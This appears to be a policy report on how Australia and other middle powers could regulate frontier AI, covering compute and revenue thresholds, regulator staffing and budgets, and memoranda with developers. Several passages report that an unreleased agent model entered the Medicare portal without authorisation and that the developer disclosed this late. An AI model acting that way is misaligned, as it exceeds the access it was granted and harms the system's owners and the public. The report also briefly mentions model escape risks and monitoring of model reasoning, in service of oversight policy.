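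Suppose an Australian law set thresholds of 10^26 operations for compute, US$500 million for worldwide revenue and one million for monthly active local accounts. The companies and figures in the table are hypothetical.

| Company | Compute test | Revenue test | Local-user test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large foreign developer with a closed model | Caught (5 × 10^26, unpublished) | Caught ($40 billion) | Caught (3 million accounts) |
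| Foreign open-weight developer | Caught (1.5 × 10^26) | Not caught ($200 million, almost none of it local) | Not caught (40,000 accounts) |
| Local company that adapts the open-weight model | Not caught on its own computation (10^22), but caught if the law adds the original developer's | Not caught ($30 million) | Caught (1.2 million accounts) |
| Cloud reseller | Not caught (trains no models) | Caught ($60 billion) | Not caught (20,000 business accounts, with 4 million people behind them) |

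All three tests cover the large foreign developer, though the compute test relies on the developer's own declaration. The developer could still avoid coverage if the law counted only Australian revenue. If it earned $400 million of its $40 billion in Australia, it would fall below a $500 million threshold.

Only the compute test covers the open-weight developer. A law that required both high compute and high revenue, as California's does for most duties, would exempt this developer, even though it has released a frontier model that nobody can withdraw.

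The local-user test covers the company that adapts this model, even though that company had no control over the original training and may know little about it. The adaptation used less than a ten-thousandth of the original training compute. If the law added the two amounts together, a small Australian firm would become a frontier developer by making a minor change. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this with an indicative rule, under which a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

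The reseller passes the revenue test even though it has not trained a model. Imposing a developer's duties on it would achieve little, because it cannot change how a closed model behaves. But the law could require it to report how many business customers use each model.

The law would cover all four companies if they had to pass any one of the three tests, but only the first if they had to pass all three. Australia would do better to use compute as the main test for developers and designation for models below the compute threshold. Revenue could then determine how much paperwork a small developer must file, but not whether the law covers it.

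### Changing a threshold without a new statute

Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. California's threshold will also cover more companies over time, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes.

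A legislature can deal with this by putting the purpose and the type of test in the statute and leaving the number to a lower-level instrument. The EU Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' Council can block. California's legislature kept more control. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, and legislators removed a proposed power for the Attorney General to change a definition by regulation. In Australia, the number could go in regulations or a ministerial instrument, which either house of parliament can normally disallow.

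A regulator with the power to change a threshold may not use it. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), drawing on press reports, describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April the Commission had not committed to a change. A statute can reduce such delay by setting review dates, and Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

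Reviewers may also disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. More models exceed it as training runs grow, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant to cover only the few leading developers. But if the law is meant to cover models above a certain level of danger, better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach a dangerous capability with less computation. The Australian ministers' words suggest that the law is meant for the leading developers. However, a model does not become safer when a competitor overtakes it, so a covered model should stay covered until the regulator decides to remove it.

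Companies need protection against arbitrary use of these powers, and the EU procedure has several safeguards worth copying. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission designates a model on other grounds, the developer can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it has classified, while protecting trade secrets. A smaller country could presume that any developer with a model on that list is covered. This would spare its regulator much of the work of estimating compute, but the country would also inherit the Commission's mistakes and delays.

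Companies must also be able to tell whether they are covered. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that California's officials, when recommending new thresholds, have to consider how easily a company can determine this and whether outsiders can verify the answer. An Australian statute could also give companies advance notice of a proposed designation, written reasons, time to comply and an appeal to a court or tribunal. For urgent cases, it could allow a provisional designation that takes effect at once and lapses after, say, ninety days unless the regulator confirms it.

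## Choosing and staffing the regulatory body

A power to designate a model or order a test is of little use until a public body has staff who can exercise it. Australian ministers have proposed a new regulator that would get technical help from the existing safety institute. A government could instead give new powers to an existing regulator, rely on an institute without legal powers, or turn its institute into the regulator. Most of the evidence comes from the UK, because it has run a safety institute since 2023 and its politicians and officials argued over all of these options during 2026.

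### Adding powers to an existing regulator

Extending an existing regulator's remit is usually the quickest option, because the regulator already has lawyers, investigators and a route for appeals. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, argued for this approach in a June debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). He opposes a single AI regulator and wants existing regulators to apply a set of principles, weighed against their duties on growth and innovation. The Labour government has taken a similar view of most AI. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, wrote in an April answer to parliament that the "vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

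Leaving AI to existing regulators makes sense for a bank's chatbot or a hospital's diagnostic tool, because the banking or medicines regulator understands the setting. It works less well for frontier models. Three British regulators, covering communications, data protection and equality, gave evidence to parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), their powers cover particular uses of AI, and none can refuse a new AI product or approve it in advance.

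The three regulators told the committee that, for tackling discrimination and similar harms, they lacked money more than legal powers. The equality regulator has had the same £17.1 million budget since 2012, which its chair called equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and if each had to hire its own frontier specialists, they would compete for the same few people. The witnesses preferred a coordinating body to a single AI regulator. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, was unconvinced, saying that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator, even though medicines also raise privacy and human rights issues. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that in September the joint committee called for an AI bill and a new AI-specific regulator.

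A small country may still do best to put its frontier team inside an existing regulator. A team of fifteen cannot run its own legal, payroll and security departments, but it can share the regulator's. The statute should give the team its own head, budget and objectives, or the regulator may move its staff to whatever is most urgent that year. A data protection authority would have a head start, because it already deals with the developers. Britain's has regular supervisory contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its statement in ITPro's *Reports*. But experience supervising companies' use of personal data does not prepare staff to judge whether a model could help build a weapon.

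### Relying on a safety institute alone

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statutory basis, yet leading developers let it test their models before release. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30, according to Narayan's answer in Parallel Parliament. Developers have also promised to act on British warnings. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that his company could stop training or releasing a model it controlled. Lord Booth Smith of Anthropic told the committee that his company would withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence agencies showed convincing evidence of danger. Both added that they cannot always switch off a model that another company hosts. The companies would also decide for themselves whether the evidence was convincing.

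Voluntary access can end for reasons unrelated to the institute or the developer. In 2026 the White House blocked British access to the latest American models, then reversed the decision after Narayan lobbied against it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that even when access continues, AISI has no power to act on a serious risk that a developer refuses to fix.

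An institute without a statute also has weaker obligations to parliament. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that the Commons committee he chairs had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation. Ministers can also reorganise such an institute easily. According to Computer Weekly, the government said in July that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This brings its staff closer to the prime minister, but a later prime minister who disliked their findings could move or shrink the institute.

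### The Commons committee's ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and a public body disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in British safeguards. The table gives each gap and adds an assessment of whether more money for AISI could close it.

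| Gap | Could a richer institute close it without new law? |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | No. It can supply evidence, but ministers must decide |
| No statutory power to obtain access to models | No |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Partly, for developers that agree to it |
| Weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment | No, beyond giving advice |
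| No required safety evidence before release | Partly. It can produce evidence but cannot delay a release to wait for it |
| No mandatory incident reporting | No, though it can receive voluntary reports |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | No |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Partly, if the developer offers the model for testing first |
| Inadequate liability and redress | No |
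| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No. It can listen to them but cannot protect them from their employers |

The committee asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law (SCL), ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would give them technical evidence, and the separate regulator that the committee wants would enforce their decisions. This division of work is sensible because a tester can estimate how much a model would help someone trying to make a pathogen, but has no mandate to decide how much help is tolerable.

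The list shows which powers Britain lacks, but it is weaker evidence that a British regulator could use them against a foreign company. An order to halt training would bind Google DeepMind's staff in London, but the regulator would have to rely on OpenAI's wish to keep its British customers to get that company to comply.

The government had shown little sign of a decision before the report. Byrne said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that senior officials had admitted they still did not know how or when the government would act. Narayan promised the same month to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable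 and no obligation on developers.

Governments normally take about two months to answer a select committee report. Twelve days after this one came out, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement on four "guardrails". According to the 10 Downing Street release, one is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing risks. This corresponds roughly to the third gap the select committee identified, but Burnham is pursuing it through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The select committee had warned ministers not to let international negotiations delay safeguards at home.

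### Whether the testers should also enforce

ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed turning AISI into the regulator. A single organisation would need only one set of managers and could act on a test result without having to explain it to another agency. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* instead recommends an independent technical body with no regulatory role.

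The strongest reason to separate testing from enforcement is that developers may tell testers less if the testers can punish them. Testers learn much from informal conversation. An engineer may mention that a safeguard failed last week, or offer an early version of a model unprompted. If the testers' employer can fine the company, the company's lawyers will want to approve every message, and the engineer will become more careful. American aviation faced this problem in the 1970s, when pilots hesitated to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration because it could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no such power, began collecting the reports instead.

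It is unclear how strong this effect would be in AI. Banks talk constantly to supervisors who can fine them, because they need a good relationship and expect the supervisor to find most problems anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic already deal with the British data protection regulator, which can fine them too. A statute can also replace some of what goodwill provided by requiring a developer to hand over its test results and give access to the model, though it cannot make engineers volunteer their hunches.

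A middle power has more to lose if a developer stops cooperating than the developer's home government, which can send inspectors. That favours a regulator with a separate institute, as Australia proposes, so long as the law sets out how they work together. When the regulator wants a model tested, it would use its legal powers to demand access. The institute would then run the test and send the results to both the regulator and the developer, and the regulator would decide what to do after hearing the developer's reply. When the institute works with a developer voluntarily, it would not share what it learns with the regulator unless it finds evidence of serious and imminent danger. Without that exception, the institute's officials could know about a threat and be unable to tell the regulator, which has the power to stop it. The developer should know which rules apply before each project starts.

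This arrangement costs more and works more slowly than a single body. The regulator also needs a few technical staff of its own, or it will have to accept the institute's findings without question and struggle to defend them in court. A country that can hire only ten testers should probably keep them in one organisation and impose the same rules between two teams within it.

### Budgets and pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists on its website funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the equivalent American body receives about $10 million a year,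 roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

Most middle powers started much smaller than Britain. Canada announced C$50 million over five years when it launched its institute in late 2024, and Australia set aside A$29.9 million for its own in a December 2025 plan. Both governments may have added money since. Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside existing technology agencies, so those agencies pay some of the costs. The EU's AI Office, the only one of these bodies that enforces rules on general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some of them worked on research policy and support for industry.

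AISI pays its technical staff more than ordinary civil service scales would allow. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers and engineers, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. The institute keeps the base salary low and adds a "technical allowance", which makes up almost half of the top figure. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that many staff still took a pay cut to join from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2025 Anthropic commonly advertised research engineering jobs in San Francisco at more than US$300,000 a year, not counting shares, which is well above AISI's maximum.

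Security clearance rules further reduce the number of eligible candidates. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that the more common clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. If Australia adopted similar rules, it would have trouble quickly hiring Australians who now work for developers in California, and they are among the most likely candidates.

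### How many testers a regulator needs

A government can make a first estimate of its staffing needs by counting the tests its regulator will run. Suppose the law covers six developers and each makes four major releases a year, which means 24 tests a year. If six people spend three weeks on each test, the work takes 432 person-weeks. A full-time tester works about 44 weeks a year after holidays, training and sickness, so the regulator needs about ten testers. These figures are assumptions, and changing them can change the estimate greatly.

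| Assumption | Tests a year | People and time per test | Person-weeks | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 24 | 6 for 3 weeks | 432 | 9.8 |
| Only three developers covered | 12 | 6 for 3 weeks | 216 | 4.9 |
| Twice as many releases | 48 | 6 for 3 weeks | 864 | 19.6 |
| Deeper tests | 24 | 10 for 6 weeks | 1,440 | 32.7 |
| Ten developers, six releases each, deeper tests | 60 | 10 for 6 weeks | 3,600 | 81.8 |
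| Foreign institutes' results replace three tests in four | 6 | 6 for 3 weeks | 108 | 2.5 |

The starting example's estimate of ten testers is probably too low. Developers do not space their releases evenly, and if three models arrive in the same three weeks, the regulator needs 18 testers at once or must leave some models waiting. Testers also have to build new tests and repair old ones. If that takes 40 per cent of their time, the regulator needs about 16 testers instead of ten. AISI's record also suggests that ten is too few. It has tested more than 30 models in about two and a half years, or roughly 12 a year, which is half the number in the example. It now has over 100 technical staff, although they also do research and build tools.

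The table counts only testers. Keeping one person on duty around the clock to receive incident reports takes five or six employees. With those employees, the 16 testers, eight lawyers and investigators, five people to review safety frameworks, and five managers and administrators, the regulator would have a staff of about 40.

Employing forty people at £110,000 each, the middle of AISI's pay range, would cost about £5.1 million a year including pension contributions. Doubling their salaries to compete harder with developers for staff would raise the total to about £10 million, less than a sixth of AISI's annual budget. A government that can afford a serious safety institute can therefore afford good salaries at a regulator, and its pay rules may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

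The tests may cost more than the staff. AISI researchers warned in July that low-budget tests can understate a model's abilities, because a model may succeed at a cyberattack only after using a lot of computing power. They wrote that the "most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator that budgets only for staff may be unable to afford those evaluations.

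### Finding more money and people

The regulator could charge developers a levy, as Australia's banking regulator does with the institutions it supervises. A £10 million budget split evenly among six developers would cost each about £1.7 million a year. But losing one developer would remove a sixth of the income, which could make officials reluctant to upset a company that is threatening to leave. So the levy should go to the treasury, and parliament should set the regulator's budget separately. The developers' home government may still call the levy a tax on its companies.

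Secondments let a regulator bring in people with recent experience for a year or two without having to match their pay permanently. A specialist on loan from a developer knows how that developer's systems work, but will return there and may learn a competitor's secrets while away. Such people can help build tests, but should not assess their own employer or its competitors. Specialists from another government's institute don't have this commercial conflict of interest, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. However, their government can recall them, perhaps just when it disagrees with the regulator's decision.

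Higher pay scales reduce the need to borrow people, though they may cause resentment among other civil servants. Higher pay also doesn't remove the conflicts of interest that arise when someone moves between government and a developer. New recruits may still hold shares in a former employer, and current staff may hope to work for one of the companies they test. A regulator can make people sell their shares and wait before joining a developer, but a long wait will put off some applicants.

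A British dispute shows how hard conflicts of interest are to manage. Matt Clifford, who chairs the public research funding agency ARIA and used to advise the prime minister on AI, took a role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She also asked the government whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping back from particular decisions. A regulator's senior staff make too many decisions about the same few companies for stepping back to work, so the statute should ban them from holding roles at those companies.

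Contracted evaluators are useful when several releases come at once. The regulator pays for a team only when it needs one, and small specialist firms may know more about a particular risk than anyone in government. But these firms often want work from developers too, and may lose it if they publish a damaging result. The regulator should choose and pay the evaluator itself, even if it recovers the cost from the developer, and require the evaluator to disclose its other clients.

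Developers may also offer free use of their models. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are giving Britain's new AI biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits and access. The programme does not regulate either company, and free access may help it do more research. A regulator should not accept such gifts, because if its daily work relied on a developer's credits, the developer could disrupt that work by withdrawing them.

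### Private governance

Some critics think no government can hire enough good people or change its rules quickly enough to regulate frontier AI directly. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the required results, and the private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. Dean Ball has proposed a voluntary version, in which developers certified by an approved private body would receive some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

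A private body can pay market salaries, hire abroad and replace an outdated test without waiting for parliament. It could also serve several countries, which would suit middle powers that cannot each staff a testing team. However, a developer that chooses its own regulator has a reason to pick a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. To prevent similar leniency, a public authority would have to license the private bodies, check their work and be able to withdraw their licences. This authority would be smaller than one that regulated developers directly, but it would still need technical staff.

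Protecting AI developers from lawsuits is a poor bargain for a middle power. A developer's home country may accept weaker rights for victims because it also gains jobs and tax revenue from the company, but a country that only uses the models gets less in return for giving up the same rights.

### Building capacity before regulating

Others think the government should learn to test models before it regulates them. Officials who have never tested a frontier model may write the wrong requirements into law, and a regulator without enough skilled staff may approve whatever it receives, giving the public false confidence. A testing institute can make mistakes and change its methods without going back to parliament.

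The British record supports part of this argument. AISI became a leading testing body without a statute, and its experience would help anyone drafting one, but regulation did not follow. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies making the most powerful models. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), found that the government had still introduced no such legislation by October 2026. The government had taken powers under the Crime and Policing Act to make some AI safety rules, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

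Some useful powers also require little testing expertise. A small team of lawyers and engineers can keep a register of developers, receive incident reports and demand documents, and the information they collect will help show which tests the regulator needs. Australia could start this work soon after its bill passes and begin compulsory testing when the regulator reports that it has enough staff. The statute should also require testing to begin by a set date, perhaps two years later, even without that report, so that a government cannot postpone it indefinitely by refusing to fund the staff.

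## Cooperation agreements with developers

Australia's bill is due in 2027 at the earliest. Until it passes, the government will learn about unreleased models mostly through what developers agree to share. Developers have reasons to agree, because they want government customers and sites for data centres. A government can record developers' commitments in a memorandum of understanding, which rests on goodwill, or in a purchasing contract, which a court can enforce. It can also attach conditions to an investment or data-centre approval, and the approving authority can enforce them.

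### What the memoranda contain

The UK government has signed memoranda with three frontier developers, all in 2025. It signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December.

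Australia signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, when the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Canberra, and published the text the same day (Australian Government, 2026). Officials were gathering material for the meeting about four weeks earlier, according to emails released by the Department of Industry (2026). Three weeks after the signing, the government used almost the same opening for a memorandum with Microsoft (Australian Government, 2026), so it seems to have a template. In October 2025, Anthropic also signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI signed one with South Korea's science ministry.

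The table compares the British and Australian agreements with frontier developers.

| | UK and Anthropic | UK and OpenAI | UK and Google DeepMind | Australia and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access for government testers | None stated | None stated | "Priority technical access" for AISI | None stated |
| Information sharing | Research with AISI on capabilities and security risks; data on how people use Anthropic's models | "May include" a new technical information-sharing programme | Exchanges on capabilities, signs of faster progress, economic effects and security risks | "Technical exchanges" with the safety institute and similar bodies; data on how people use the models |
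| Investment | Explore work on supply chains and infrastructure | Explore a role in the government's AI Growth Zones | Support automated laboratories | Explore a larger local presence; follow the government's data-centre expectations |
| Public-sector use | Explore tools for online government services | Identify uses across government | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer | Explore support for the public service's AI plan |
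| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months | Not stated |
| Legally binding | No | No | No | No |

Only Google DeepMind's memorandum promises access to its models. "Priority" access could mean a month before release or the day after, and the text doesn't say whether testers may try the model with its safeguards switched off. AISI also tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but under separate partnerships that the memoranda mention without giving their terms. A government that copied the British texts would therefore lack clear terms for access to models, which matter most to a regulator.

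In its announcement of the Australian agreement, Anthropic went further than the signed text. It promised to share findings on new capabilities and risks, and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The Australian institute should ask for both commitments in writing. The memorandum allows "separate arrangements" on particular subjects, which could include a binding contract.

The four memoranda also impose no duty to report incidents, and none requires either side to publish an account of what it has delivered.

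### Purchasing contracts

A purchasing agency has more power over a developer than a minister with a memorandum, because it can sue over a broken contract or stop paying. Anthropic says its selection to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's website, builds on its 2025 memorandum. Once a project like this reaches the contract stage, the government can require the developer to give notice before changing the model, and let the safety institute test the version the public will use.

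Contracts usually cover only the product sold. The agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model, so ordinary terms for buying ChatGPT would not have applied to it. A government could add a contract clause requiring every AI supplier to report unauthorised entry into any government system by any of the supplier's models, including those in training. This would need no legislation, but it would bind only companies that sell to the government.

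Procurement rules limit what a government can offer in exchange for access. Under the DeepMind memorandum, taking part must not help or harm the company in competitive bids. Australia's agreement with Anthropic likewise rules out any preference for the company in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. A minister should therefore not trade a contract for early access to a model, but can require every bidder to meet the same testing condition.

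OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law, recommends that agencies ban frontier systems from government devices unless they have passed a recognised safety evaluation. For sensitive work, it would extend the ban to products that rely on unevaluated models. A middle power could adopt the same rule as purchasing policy, and OpenAI would find it awkward to object to a rule it has recommended for the United States.

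### Investment and data-centre approvals

Australian foreign investment law already lets the Treasurer attach conditions to an approval, with penalties for breaking them. The parliamentary committee wants to add a licence for large data centres that would cover matters such as power, water and location. Piper Alderman notes that the committee did not settle who would need a licence or who would issue it.

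A developer often rents a data centre from someone else. OpenAI has a memorandum with NEXTDC, an Australian data-centre company, for a large campus at Eastern Creek in Sydney. NEXTDC owns the site, and OpenAI intends to be one of its first customers. A condition on NEXTDC's approval would apply to OpenAI only if NEXTDC had to include it in its agreement with OpenAI. To impose safety duties on the developer directly, the government would have to license major tenants as well as owners.

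Conditions can also help a regulator with its costs. The committee asked the government to consider making large projects reserve some computing capacity for public-interest uses, which could include testing models. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* welcomes the idea but calls it insufficient, and proposes a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenue of AI companies and data-centre operators. Reserved capacity would give the safety institute computing power for its work, but the institute would still have to obtain the models from developers.

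The government began consulting on AI training and large data centres in September with *Getting it right* (2026), from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It should settle its conditions before it approves the first big projects. Chatham House, a London research institute, advises middle powers that ally themselves with an AI superpower to bargain with their land, energy and market access when they commit. The same advice applies to negotiating with companies, which have less reason to make concessions once they have their permits.

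### Early access in return for local training

UA.News reports that early access under the Australian committee's October proposal would go to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security. The final report keeps early access for Australian agencies when frontier training happens in Australia.

Early access would let the directorate learn what a model can do to Australian networks before criminals or foreign governments can use it. If access began during training, officials might also see dangerous behaviour at the stage when the Medicare incident happened. The government's cyber chief is urging Anthropic and OpenAI to train in Australia, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). Under the committee's recommendations, a company that agreed might also have to pay Australian writers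 and artists, disclose its training data and bring its own electricity supply, requirements it could avoid by training elsewhere.

The condition also needs to define "training", which could mean only the first long run or also include every later adjustment. A developer might do just the minor adjustments in Sydney. Some companies may be reluctant to hand an unreleased model to an agency that also conducts offensive cyber operations. The government could address this by placing the model with the safety institute and letting the directorate's specialists test it there.

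Britain obtained a promise of priority access from DeepMind that does not depend on where the company trains its models. Australia could ask now for the same promise from any developer that wants a closer relationship, and apply the local-training condition only to deeper access, such as inspecting models partway through a training run.

### Whether developers keep voluntary promises

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the best-known set of voluntary promises. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

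Anyone could check whether companies kept the promise to publish a framework, because it had a deadline and required a public document. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had frameworks well before the deadline, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs close to it. xAI had only a draft by then and finished its framework in August 2025. Several smaller signatories missed the deadline.

Establishing whether companies keep their promises has been harder. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published information about its safety testing only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on a new model, so neither side could prove its case.

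Companies can also rewrite a framework after publishing it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It also removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework. Outsiders noticed because OpenAI publishes the document. They can't check the promise to hold back a dangerous model in the same way, because they rarely hear about models a company decides not to build or release.

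OpenAI made further promises after the Medicare incident. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised and offered to help develop ways for AI developers and governments to disclose and respond to such events. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Australia cannot tell whether the review is complete, because OpenAI holds the records. It could ask for a delivery date, a written report and an outside expert to check a sample of the logs.

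### What OpenAI and Anthropic would accept in law

OpenAI concedes in its June 2026 blueprint that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". The blueprint would give a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US equivalent of a safety institute. Anthropic published its own framework that month and later shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

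| What a regulator needs | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Yes | Yes |
| Outside checks | Annual audits of large developers; periodic technical assessments above a capability threshold | Regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce |
| Tests before release | By CAISI, for the most capable models, once it has the staff | Developers must test for serious risks |
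| Incident reports | Critical incidents involving deployed models | Major incidents; evaluators also report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | None for CAISI | A federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request |
| Effect on American state laws | Overrides those on the same risks | Overrides some of them |

Much of this matches what Australian ministers have proposed, and they can cite it if a developer calls their bill unreasonable. OpenAI also wants common audit standards across jurisdictions, so a small regulator might accept an audit done for US regulators and free its own staff for other work. The technical assessments it proposes would cover highly capable models used internally, which a foreign regulator can hardly see. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers of very large models, and only if their annual AI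 revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover investor-funded laboratories that earn too little to meet the revenue test.

The restrictions would leave a middle power with less than it needs. OpenAI's blueprint calls for reports on critical incidents involving deployed models, but the Medicare incident involved an unreleased one. Kwon later told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reports of similar incidents, so the company may now accept a wider duty. Drafters of an Australian law should explicitly cover training and internal deployment rather than rely on an assurance given at a hearing.

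OpenAI would also let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI had not finished its evaluation by a statutory deadline. Developers need some protection from a slow agency, but a regulator with ten testers would often miss the deadline when several models were submitted at once. A better rule would let the regulator extend the deadline once, with written reasons, when early results point to a serious risk.

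Under Anthropic's proposal, the US government could stop a model only by showing a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could take the case to court, so an Australian regulator worried about a model would have to persuade American officials first. That test may suit an order that stops a model everywhere, but it is far too strict for suspending a service in one country, where a mistake does less harm and the developer can keep operating elsewhere.

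### Capture and knowledge

Critics of these partnerships worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* describes how officials who depend on a company's tools may become more inclined to favour it in policy decisions. The British government already uses OpenAI's GPT-4o in Consult, a tool that sorts public responses to consultations, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. Consult could therefore be used to sort responses about how to regulate OpenAI.

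Officials may also soften their criticism to keep access that a company can withdraw. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a separate research memorandum between the two organisations, covering shared data and joint publications. Researchers who write papers with a company's staff may find it harder to publish a damaging result about its next model. Ministers who have just announced the company's investment have a further conflict of interest.

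*U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) shows how some observers saw the first British memorandum. The government signed it in the same week that it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The timing is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because ministers had their own political reasons for stressing security and growth, and the institute has continued to test Anthropic's models.

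One argument for close cooperation is that only the developer knows much about a model before release. AISI had worked with DeepMind for two years before the research memorandum, including on model testing. The two now study together how to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A regulator that kept its distance would have to learn about such methods from published papers, perhaps months later.

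Cooperation has been less reliable at getting developers to report bad news quickly. Godde reported in *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer* that OpenAI's president signed a memorandum with the premier in August 2026. That same month, OpenAI learned that its model had entered the Medicare portal on 18 June. It told the federal government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. OpenAI's good relations with South Australia evidently did not give it a reliable way to warn the federal government.

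Governments should therefore use these agreements to learn about the models, and pass laws requiring companies to disclose the information they have a reason to hold back. They can reduce the risk of capture by putting different officials in charge of testing and investment.

### Clauses to insist on

A negotiator should replace the broad language of the existing memoranda with terms that either side can check. The periods below are suggestions.

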